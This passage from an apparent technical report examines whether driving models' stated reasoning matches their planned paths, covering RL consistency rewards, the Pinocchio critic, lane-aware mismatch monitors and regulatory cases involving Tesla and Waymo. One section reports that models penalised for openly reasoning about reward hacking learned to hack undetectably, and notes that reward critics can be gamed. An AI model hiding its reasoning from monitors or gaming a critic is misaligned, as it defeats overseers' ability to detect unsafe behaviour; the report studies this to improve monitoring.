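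The evidence from many scenes therefore suggests that stated reasoning has a moderate influence on the path in Alpamayo 1.5, although the null result from one scene remains unexplained. How much this influence matters in familiar traffic depends on whether it builds up as it did in CARLA. The KAIST study could not show this because it measured single plans. Nguyen and colleagues have encouraged developers with suitable data to repeat their tests under familiar conditions.

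## Training and monitoring models so that words and path agree

Reinforcement learning (RL) may partly explain why Alpamayo 1.5's path responds more to its stated reasoning than Alpamayo R1's does. NVIDIA's RL training includes a reward for text that matches the path. A similar check can run while the car drives, so that a mismatch serves as a warning.

### The rewards in Alpamayo-R1

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce the recorded path and its accompanying text. The loss rises when either is wrong, but it includes no extra penalty for contradictions between them. In an example from *Alpamayo-R1*, an imitation-trained model generated a written plan to stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never continued.

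The RL stage uses three rewards. For the reasoning-quality reward, a large reasoning model grades the generated text from 0 to 5 against a reference text for the same scene. The top grade requires both the right behaviour and the right causes.

A simple program computes the consistency reward. It converts the planned path into basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the intended behaviour it extracts from the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either doesn't or if the program can't interpret the text.

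The third reward scores path quality by penalizing collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path. Training uses GRPO, the group comparison method described in Section 5.

| Training | ADE (m) | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| RL: reasoning | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| RL: reasoning and consistency | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
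| RL: reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

The paper's headline gains, 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in consistency, come from the third row. The second row shows the risk of rewarding explanations alone, since the text came closer to the reference but matched the model's own path less often than before RL.

The same critic produced both the reasoning reward and the reasoning grades, so some of that gain may reflect the model learning to score highly with the critic. The fall in ADE is better evidence of a real change, because ADE does not depend on the text. All of these results come from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, about a twentieth the size of the models NVIDIA first released.

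During RL, the language model writes the path itself as a series of tokens, but in use, a second network generates the path. Any gain in agreement between words and path therefore has to carry over to that network.

### Which released models had RL

The name "Alpamayo-R1" refers both to a paper about RL and to a set of released weights that were probably trained without it. NVIDIA published those weights in December 2025 and soon renamed them Alpamayo 1. The model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), does not mention RL. A Hugging Face user, dedarrow, reported that NVIDIA's FAQ describes the release as trained by imitation only. The same user found that the model's text often contradicted its path. In one case the text described nudging left past a parked car, but the path curved right.

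Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with RL, according to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026). NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* confirms that Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model whose weights were released in August 2026, was too.

NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, an overview of the whole model family, describes RL as the third stage of training and repeats the 37% figure without limiting it to particular models, so readers could wrongly assume that every model had RL. The studies in Section 6 that compared Alpamayo R1 with Alpamayo 1.5 were probably comparing a model trained only by imitation with one that also had RL.

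### Better paths without better reasons

RL can improve a model's driving without improving its explanations. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an Alpamayo model, one trained with RL and one trained by imitation, on 200 recorded scenes. An annotator judged whether the two models' reasoning differed and whether each model's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which model's path was closer to the human driver's.

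The sideways position improved most reliably in scenes where the annotator also preferred the RL model's reasoning. But the path often improved where the reasoning was unchanged, and even where it was worse. The imitation-trained model had the better path only in scenes where the reasoning had changed and neither model's reasoning fitted the scene.

This comparison is small, with 200 scenes split into six groups. The paper also doesn't identify the earlier model. If it was Alpamayo 1, differences in the language model and training data could explain some of the improvement. Still, the result is consistent with a planner that gets much of its information directly from the images and so can improve without better text.

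### Five checks along the chain

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve the driving. They built a planner that generates a scene description, a justification, a decision (such as "yield" and "lane keeping") and finally a path. An output has to pass five checks:

1. The description fits the camera image.
2. The justification follows from the description.
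3. The decision follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the decision.
5. The path does what the justification claims.

Each check R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the overall result is their product:

F = R₁ · R₂ · R₃ · R₄ · R₅

Foutter and colleagues prove that, with a perfect judge, passing all five checks is a necessary condition for faithful reasoning. If the model derives each part from the one before, each part must reflect its predecessor. A failure therefore shows that the model did not derive at least one part from the one before.

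The proof assumes that the model uses words in their ordinary sense and correctly does what it says, but neither is guaranteed. ORION's path responded about as much to shuffled words as to the original text. A car that brakes too late for its stated stop fails the fourth check because it lacks skill.

Passing all five checks does not prove that the words caused the path, because both can fit the scene independently (Section 6). Suppose a planner has learned to stop when the car ahead stops. Behind a car stopped at a red light, it describes the light correctly, gives the light as its reason for stopping, decides to stop, and plans a path that stops. It passes every check, but it would have run the light if the car ahead had.

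Ruling this out requires an intervention like the text edits in Section 6. The paper's strict definition of faithfulness requires that the path change with such edits and that the image have no direct influence on the path. A practical planner could hardly meet the second condition, because the words "lane keeping" do not specify where the lane goes.

### The Pinocchio critic

Interventions are slow to run during training, so Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to estimate whether an output passes each check. Its 40,000 training examples came equally from four sources: recorded drives with explanations written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the planner's own outputs, examples with one part swapped in from another scene, and examples that Gemini altered to create a contradiction.

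Gemini also labelled every example. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority view of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio was 87% accurate overall on unseen examples, with passes and failures weighted equally.

RL then used the reward

r = −ADE + Σᵢ log cᵢ + format reward

where cᵢ is the critic's estimated probability that the output passes check i. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on one check, the reward drops by 2.2, as much as it would for 2.2 metres of extra ADE. The format reward is for following the required structure.

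The table shows how a planner trained on American roads performed on about 20,000 scenes in Germany. The third column gives results after training in which a language model rewarded reasoning that matched the expert's, much as in *Alpamayo-R1*. All figures except ADE are percentages of outputs that passed.

| Check | Imitation only | RL: path accuracy | RL: language-model judge | RL: Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
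| Description fits image | 48.0 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Justification fits description | 68.5 | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Decision fits justification | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Path fits decision | 60.1 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Path fits justification | 43.2 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| All five | 27.7 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| ADE (m) | 6.12 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

The reported faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between the RL result of 61.4 and the other two RL results. Foutter and colleagues report that ADE worsens by about 5%, although the averages in the table differ by only 3.7%.

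Pinocchio mainly improved results on the last two checks, which involve the path. It did worse than the language-model judge on the checks of the description and the justification, where the critic was also least accurate. Gemini supplied both the critic's training labels and the final verdicts, so part of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to Gemini's judgments.

Another version of the planner was trained with a reward closer to a causal test, based on swapping in reasoning from earlier outputs. It passed all five checks only 43.9% of the time, hardly more often than the version rewarded for path accuracy alone. Either this reward was too weak, or making the text affect the path is a separate problem from making the two agree.

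To test rare situations, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini add hazards to 66 scenes, such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists. The Pinocchio-trained planner responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is a difference between about five scenes and three.

The Pinocchio-trained planner's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes, compared with 16 for the version trained on path accuracy and about ten for Alpamayo 1.5. In at least 16 of the 21, its reasoning did not correctly account for the response. Even a planner trained for consistency thus seems to react to many hazards without using its stated reasoning.

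### How often Alpamayo 1.5's words and path disagree

A monitor running alongside the planner could still use a mismatch between words and path as a useful warning. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studied this with 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5. The model drove in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real camera recordings.

They first checked whether each text was reliable enough to check a path against. A reliable text had to fit the scene, propose a safe manoeuvre and give a coherent reason for it. Of the 150 texts, 50 (33.3%) failed, and 43 of those included something that did not fit the scene. The texts were mostly reliable for keeping the lane (61 of 75) and following a vehicle (40 of 52), but not for lane changes (16 of 42).

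Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 paths that matched their text (3%). If the nine unsafe paths had been distributed at random, seven or more would have been among the mismatches about once in 1,000 tries.

The percentages do not estimate how often this happens on the road, because Yu and colleagues deliberately chose varied scenes and manoeuvres, and only nine paths were unsafe. One annotator labelled most of the outputs for both agreement and safety, so one judgement may have influenced the other. A second annotator checked only ten outputs and agreed with both labels on all ten.

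### Measuring from the lane

Comparing text with a path automatically is difficult because the text refers to lanes and the path is a list of positions. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's text described a nudge to the left round a rubbish bin. The path matched the text, taking the car 1.5 metres left relative to the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. However, the road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The left–right test in Section 6 could not distinguish movement within the lane from the curve of the road.

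The lane-aware monitor built by Yu and colleagues takes possible routes from a detailed map and picks the one that the path follows most closely:

best route = the route j that minimizes Σₖ eₖⱼ²

where eₖⱼ is the sideways distance from point k of the path to the centre of route j. A judge, usually a language model, receives the text, the path's positions and these distances. It scores the match from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

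Yu and colleagues compared monitors by F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are right) and recall R (the share of mismatches found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases and movements, no judge | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Raw positions, Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.58 |
| Lane-relative, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |
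| Raw positions, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Lane-relative, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Raw positions, Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.56 |
| Lane-relative, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

Lane-relative evidence helped every judge, mostly by reducing false alarms. It mattered more than the choice of judge. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, did better with this evidence than Claude Opus 5.5 did without it. The lane-aware monitor also had adapted instructions and examples, which may explain part of the gain.

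The first row is a reconstruction of the consistency check from *Alpamayo-R1*. The original may work better, but the low score means RL may have rewarded some mismatches and penalized some correct manoeuvres on bends.

The lane-aware monitor still lacks information about other vehicles, so it cannot directly check whether a car is keeping its distance from them. Speed is also an obstacle. Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second, but Qwen3.5-4B took about 30 seconds per check. Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of text, took a tenth of a second but raised many more false alarms than Claude Opus 5.5. Requiring two consecutive alarms raised Qwen3.5-4B's precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered its recall from 0.88 to 0.60.

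### Does training on the check weaken the warning?

A consistency check may stop working as a monitor if the developer also uses it as a reward. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans follow a wrong cue, and the check flags 60 of them. RL could correct those 60 paths, leaving 40 bad plans. Or it could change the 60 texts to match the paths, leaving all 100 bad plans with none of them flagged. Both changes would raise the consistency score by the same amount.

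Language models have shown a related effect. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* reports OpenAI's finding that models rewarded for reward hacking but punished for reasoning openly about it learned to hack in ways that monitoring did not detect. Vague text can also pass a consistency check. Gemini labelled Pinocchio's data under instructions to count a justification as consistent with the path if it made no specific claim about the car's motion.

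However, a consistency reward differs from a punishment for revealing bad reasoning, because a planner that follows the car ahead can get the full reward if that is also its stated plan. The reward also appears to change paths as well as words, since adding it in *Alpamayo-R1* reduced ADE from 2.19 to 1.92 metres. Alpamayo 1.5 had been through RL, but seven of its nine unsafe paths in the sample of reliable texts still disagreed with the text.

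The warning survived RL in that last result, but RL may still have weakened it. To find out, researchers would need to measure what share of the same model's unsafe paths the monitor catches before and after RL. The lane-aware monitor may have stayed useful partly because it uses evidence that the training check lacked. Until someone makes that comparison, the cautious choice is to keep the monitor out of the reward, just as developers keep test data out of training.

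### Safety limits that ignore the words

Other monitors check the path without reading the text. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal limits on a car's motion. In simplified form, its rule for following another vehicle requires a gap of at least

d = vρ + v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where v is the car's speed, ρ its reaction time and b its braking rate, while v_f and B are the speed and hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. If both travel at 15 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 21.6 metres. A plan that leaves 12 metres fails, whatever reason the model gives for it.

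A monitor can also compare the planned path with the predicted movements of other road users and switch to a fallback controller if it finds a hazard. This limits the harm from a bad plan even if nobody knows what objective produced it. But each such safeguard covers only certain kinds of harm, as some of the faults in earlier sections show.

| Behaviour | Safe-distance limit | Traffic-rule check | Text compared with path |
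|---|---|---|---|
| Following the car ahead through a red light | Only if other traffic is close | Yes, if it knows the light is red | If the text is to stop |
| Continuing towards a pedestrian | Yes, if it detects the pedestrian | Yes, at a crossing | If the text is to stop |
| Going round a stop line in the oncoming lane | Only if a vehicle is coming | Yes | If the text is to wait or keep lane |
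| Staying stopped after the light turns green | No | Rarely | If the text is to proceed |
| Braking for a harmless parked van | No | No | Not if the text is to brake for it |

Comparing a model's text with its planned path can reveal some wrong objectives before they cause danger, but only if the text describes better driving than the path. A safe-distance limit works even when both are wrong, but it needs accurate information about the surroundings.

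Yu and colleagues also tested two simple monitors that do not use the text. One raised an alarm if another road user was within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It caught four of the nine unsafe paths and raised 33 false alarms on the 91 safe ones. The other looked for unusual camera images, and its better version caught three unsafe paths, with 16 false alarms. The lane-aware monitor with Claude Opus 5.5 caught seven, with 18 false alarms.

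The comparison favours the lane-aware monitor, because people had already removed the unreliable texts. AlpaSim also doesn't supply the traffic-light states and physical boundaries that more advanced safety monitors need. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, five agreed with the text, so even a perfect consistency monitor would miss them.

False alarms matter more when an alarm triggers a fallback, because an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a crash. When only the lowest score raised an alarm, the lane-aware monitors were right 77% to 88% of the time but found only 27% to 42% of mismatches. Yu and colleagues suggest this setting for disruptive responses such as a fallback manoeuvre, and a looser one for logging plans for engineers to review later.

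## Traffic violations on public roads and their possible causes

A traffic violation on a public road can have any of the four causes described in Section 1. A fifth possible cause is a failure in the maps, remote operators or other parts that the car depends on, while the driving model itself works properly.

### Five explanations for one red light

Suppose a car stops at a red light and then drives on before the light turns green.

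| Explanation | What the car's records would show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A setting the developer chose | The car does this only under fixed conditions | Read the design documents, or switch the setting off |
| A habit copied from human drivers | The car detects the red light and goes anyway | See whether drivers in the training data did the same at similar junctions |
| A failure to perceive | The system missed the light or recorded the wrong colour | Replay the scene with a clearer view of the light |
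| A proxy objective | The car detects the red light and drives smoothly, but moves off with another cue, such as the next lane | Replay the scene without that cue |
| A fault elsewhere in the system | A map error, a wrong remote instruction or a driver's foot on the accelerator | Correct that part and replay the scene |

The car's records can mislead about perception. The driver's display may show a red light because one output of the network detects it, even if the planner makes little use of that information. For example, VAD-Base detected objects that had little effect on its path (Section 3).

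Distinguishing a copied habit from a proxy objective requires checking the training data. If the recorded drivers often set off when the next lane began to move, the model has copied them. If they waited for their own light to turn green and the model sets off anyway, it has learned to follow the neighbouring traffic.

The explanations can also overlap. A developer who discovers that a model copies an illegal driving habit and does not correct it has in effect chosen that behaviour.

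### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla released a feature called "rolling stop" to drivers testing an early version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance system. The feature let a car drive through an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h) without stopping.

Tesla listed the conditions for its rolling-stop feature in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The driver had to switch the feature on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The car also needed good visibility and had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any of these conditions failed, the car came to a complete stop.

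The rolling stop was a setting that Tesla chose. Poor perception can't explain the violation, because the feature worked only when the car had recognized the junction and found it empty. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided the day after the second meeting to issue a recall disabling the feature in 53,822 cars. It knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the feature. Tesla's web page *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* describes the recall as "proactively issued".

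A 2023 recall of FSD is harder to interpret because Tesla gave no cause this time. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* covers manoeuvres that could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs", such as going straight on from a turn-only lane, but does not show whether Tesla had designed the behaviour.

### Copying a rule that people break

Disabling a feature doesn't remove the same behaviour from a model that learns it from human drivers. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated a new version of FSD in 2023 and said it contained no line of code to make the car stop at a stop sign, according to Tesmanian's *Elon Musk Shows Tesla FSD Beta V12 Live Test Drive on X*. The car news site InsideEVs reported that the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping.

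During the drive, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said, citing Tesla's data, that only 0.5% of human drivers stop fully at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. The 0.5% figure is only a rough guide, because Elluswamy mentioned it during a demonstration and did not define a full stop or describe the sample. But if it is even approximately right, a car trained simply to imitate human drivers would learn to roll through stop signs.

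Changing the balance of the training data is harder than it may seem. Suppose a developer has 10,000 recordings of drivers at stop signs. In 50 of them the driver stops, and in the other 9,950 the driver rolls through at 8 km/h. If the scenes are otherwise alike and training penalizes the squared error in speed, the model does best by predicting the average, 7.96 km/h. Counting each full stop w times changes the prediction to

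v = (9,950 · 8) / (9,950 + 50w)

With w = 199, full stops have half the total weight, but the model still rolls through at 4 km/h. A model that picks the single most likely path would stop fully once w exceeded 199. Removing the rolling stops from the data makes both models stop fully.

However, that leaves only 50 recordings, and they may be unusual. If most of those drivers stopped because another car was crossing, the model could learn to stop fully for crossing traffic instead of for the sign. The developer would have replaced a copied habit with a proxy objective, and would be able to notice this only at an empty junction.

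Teslarati described a federal study of whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human driving that bends traffic rules, such as creeping forward at stop signs.

### Red lights and wrong-way driving under FSD

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). It covers every Tesla equipped with the system, an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 reports at the opening, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Of these, 44 were complaints and the rest were media reports or crash reports that Tesla must file by law.

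| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The reported violations are unconfirmed, and some reports involve more than one behaviour. The investigation includes the older FSD Beta, so some reports may concern software that relied more on hand-written rules than the current version does.

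In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely before it drove into the junction. It had therefore responded to either the light or the cars stopped in front of it. It may then have misread its own light, mistaken another lane's green arrow for its own, or followed the neighbouring traffic. The public documents don't show which of these happened. An engineer could test the last two explanations by replaying the crash in simulation without the other lane's signal or the neighbouring traffic, and checking whether the car still sets off.

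Some drivers complained that the system failed to detect the light correctly or displayed the wrong colour. These cases look more like perception failures, but the complaints are not detailed enough to confirm it.

Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA took this as a sign that the problem may be repeatable. A rough calculation shows why. If the 25 red-light reports fell at random on 100,000 equally busy junctions, the probability that any two would share a junction is about

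(25 · 24 / 2) / 100,000 = 0.3%

A cluster of incidents at one junction suggests a local cause, such as an unusual arrangement of signals, a map error, or nearby traffic that moves while the car's own light is red. However, some junctions are busier than others, and drivers who hear of one incident may be more likely to report another. A general tendency to copy human red-light running would probably produce incidents over a wider area. NHTSA understands that Tesla has acted to address the problem at Joppa, but does not describe the fix. If Tesla corrected a map, that would suggest the fault was in neither perception nor a proxy objective. If it added training data from the junction, either could still be the cause.

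The causes of the wrong-way cases are equally uncertain. A car may enter an opposing lane because it fails to detect the double yellow line, or because its map or route is wrong. It may also cut a bend because it steers toward the next route point, as TransFuser did in simulation (Section 2).

### What NHTSA has requested from Tesla

By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to the *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) it sent to Tesla. Complaints had risen from 44, and the total number of reports from 58 to 80. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* understated the increase by comparing the 62 complaints with the earlier total of 58, which included crash and media reports.

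For each crash, NHTSA requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It asked what signals, signs and lane markings the system perceived, whether it perceived them correctly, and whether they conflicted with the map. It also requested the planned manoeuvre and the driver's steering, braking and acceleration. With good answers, NHTSA could distinguish many perception failures from map errors and driver inputs.

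The material NHTSA requested from Tesla would be less useful for telling a copied habit from a proxy objective. NHTSA did not specifically request the driving recordings used in training, or replays with a single cue removed, although Tesla has to describe any relevant simulations it has run. The regulator's main concern is whether drivers receive enough warning to intervene, so it could finish the investigation and order a remedy without establishing what the model had learned.

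Tesla has needed more time to answer NHTSA. In January 2026, it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). The records came from a keyword search and many were unrelated to traffic violations, so the number is not a count of incidents. In March, NHTSA extended the deadline for Tesla's account of its tests and software changes. The two had agreed to limit this account to FSD (Supervised), the current version. Later that month, NHTSA gave Tesla until 17 April to complete the crash timelines. Reuters (2026) reported that the investigation was still active in May, and none of these documents identifies a cause.

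Tesla's main public reply concerns responsibility. Ott reports that the company has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and they must be ready to take over. Many drivers involved in accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically, but neither these accounts nor Tesla's argument explains why the car went through the light.

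### Crashes in glare and fog

Another NHTSA investigation of FSD comes closer to identifying a cause. It concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and fog. FSD relies on cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect that its view had deteriorated or alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). This is good evidence of a perception failure, since a planner can't respond properly to a vehicle the system hasn't detected. NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, its next stage, in March 2026.

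Tesla judged that an update to the system for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine original crashes. The company also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. When records are incomplete, the manufacturer as well as the public can miss incidents.

### Speeding by design and in school zones

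Tesla's FSD sometimes speeds because the company set it to. In *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, Tesla requests permission for FSD to exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic does, arguing that matching the traffic can be the appropriate way to drive. In 98% of the 680 samples Tesla analysed, the car was travelling no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it.

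All of these samples had at least one other vehicle travelling in the same direction, so they provide little evidence about speeding on an empty street. The comparison also takes the surrounding drivers as the standard, so a car that matches their speed could still be driving too fast, for instance if they are all speeding past a school.

Reuters interviewed nine people who had labelled driving videos for Tesla. Five said that the clips regularly showed cars speeding under Full Self-Driving, and that engineers and others treated this as a low priority. One said that cars often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive mode called "Mad Max". Another described a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions.

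If the accounts are accurate, the speeding may have begun because the model copied human drivers, but Tesla's engineers knew about it and chose which problems to fix first. In "Mad Max" mode, some of the speeding may also have been intended, because the setting is more aggressive.

In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, and on 9 October it opened a file to decide whether to begin a defect investigation. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars and lists four reports, three of them from social media, with no crashes or injuries. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition to grant or deny it, so the deadline is about 21 January 2027, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*.

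Even if the videos show speeding, they can't establish its cause. A robotaxi might be designed to keep up with faster traffic, fail to read the sign, or use a map that lacks the school zone. It might also have learned the street's ordinary limit, which applies for most of the day. Engineers could test the last possibility by replaying the same street with the zone active and inactive. If the system reads the sign correctly both times but the car doesn't change its speed, the fault is in how the system responds to the sign.

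### Waymo and the stopped school bus

The robotaxi company Waymo has given a much more specific explanation for one group of violations. In September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove round the front of the bus and along its far side while children were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

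NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the underlying fault. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off.

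This case is better described as a fault elsewhere in the system than as a wrong objective that a planner learned from data. Waymo's engineers had designed the car to get out of the way, and a change to another part of the system made it do so at the wrong time. The fix fits this explanation, since the updated software no longer gives getting out of the way priority over staying put for the bus. From outside, the behaviour would look like a proxy objective, because the car drove competently and avoided collisions while following an aim that usually fits with good driving.

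Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and filed the recall in December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company as saying it is proud of its safety record and has far fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and messaged a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether the bus's signals were active. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator.

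The immediate cause in January was human error, although the car's request for help suggests that its system was uncertain about the signals. A tally of school-bus violations would count this incident with the earlier ones, but a software update that corrects the priority rule would not prevent it. The Austin school district knew of 20 incidents by early January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Waymo linked only 12 citations across its fleet to the software fault, so other causes may have contributed, though not every incident leads to a citation.

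Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin. A model trained on recordings of that street could learn to pass a stopped school bus by copying them.

### How far Waymo's system is end-to-end

Waymo's recall report describes a method for predicting other road users' behaviour and a separate feature for priority vehicles. Engineers could identify which of these had changed and how that affected the car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on another recall in May 2026, also separates detection from response. According to the report, a Waymo car on a faster road could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross and slow down, but not stop.

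These descriptions do not fit a single network that turns sensor data into a path with no identifiable steps in between. They could fit a system that uses learned components throughout, even one trained jointly, since some end-to-end models keep recognizable perception and prediction stages (Section 1). In either case, Waymo could look for the cause by examining the prediction and the priority rule separately.

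In *Article 39*, Tesla describes the core of FSD as a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", and argues that FSD's path planning is incompatible with traditional rules-based regulation. If such a network runs a red light, there may be no priority rule for an engineer to inspect.

### What Tesla calls emergent

Tesla attributes much of FSD's good driving to "natural emergent properties" of this learning. In *Article 39*, it says these include avoiding collisions, keeping safe distances, and understanding traffic rules and signals. Musk similarly said during the 2023 demonstration that the system could read signs without being taught to read.

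Some of these behaviours are emergent only in a loose sense. In imitation learning, the recorded path is the label, so a car that stops at red lights because the recorded drivers did has learned what its training data specified. Recognizing signs is a better example of emergence if nobody labelled the signs and the network learned to use them only because they helped it predict the path. Stopping fully at stop signs is a poor example, because Tesla trained the system specifically to do it.

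The accounts from former employees also suggest that some of FSD's competence came from targeted work. Several told Reuters that before the 2025 robotaxi launch in Austin, Tesla filmed the service area extensively and labellers annotated the video so that the software could handle particular situations. Five said specific teams worked on FSD's trouble recognizing school buses. Other behaviour could still be emergent, but such work makes it hard for outsiders to tell what the network learned unaided.

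*Article 39* includes tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Tesla says it did not train FSD specifically for them. A test counted as a failure if the safety driver had to take over to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. Tesla reports no safety-critical events.

| Situation | Failures | Tests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out of a bus lane | 95 | 1,329 | 7.1% |
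| Stop sign | 191 | 2,707 | 7.1% |
| Motorway exit | 51 | 861 | 5.9% |
| Traffic light | 846 | 34,024 | 2.5% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 161 | 47,474 | 0.3% |
| Giving way to a tram | 0 | 1,181 | 0% |

The high failure rate at stop signs is consistent with the model having kept some of the human habit of rolling through them. But the failure rate at motorway exits was nearly as high, and no widespread illegal habit obviously explains that. The table also doesn't show what the car was about to do when the driver took over.

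Traffic-light failures were no more common in rain (66 of 3,312 tests, or 2.0%) than overall, so rain on the cameras was probably not the main cause. Location made more difference, with daytime failure rates ranging from 0.6% in one city to 4.1% in another. The cars drove the same six routes 611 times, so a few awkward junctions could account for many of the failures, as one junction did for several of the incidents in Maryland.

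### What the withheld records could settle

For some crashes, the public can't find out which system was driving. In July 2025, a Tesla ran a stop sign in New Jersey and hit another car, killing its driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" but redacted other fields. The public record doesn't show whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for highways.

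The cause depends on which system the car was using. If it was using FSD, the system failed at something it is supposed to do. If it was using Autopilot, the driver may have relied on a highway system at an ordinary junction, and the crash would not be evidence of what FSD had learned. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe the same uncertainty about other deaths.

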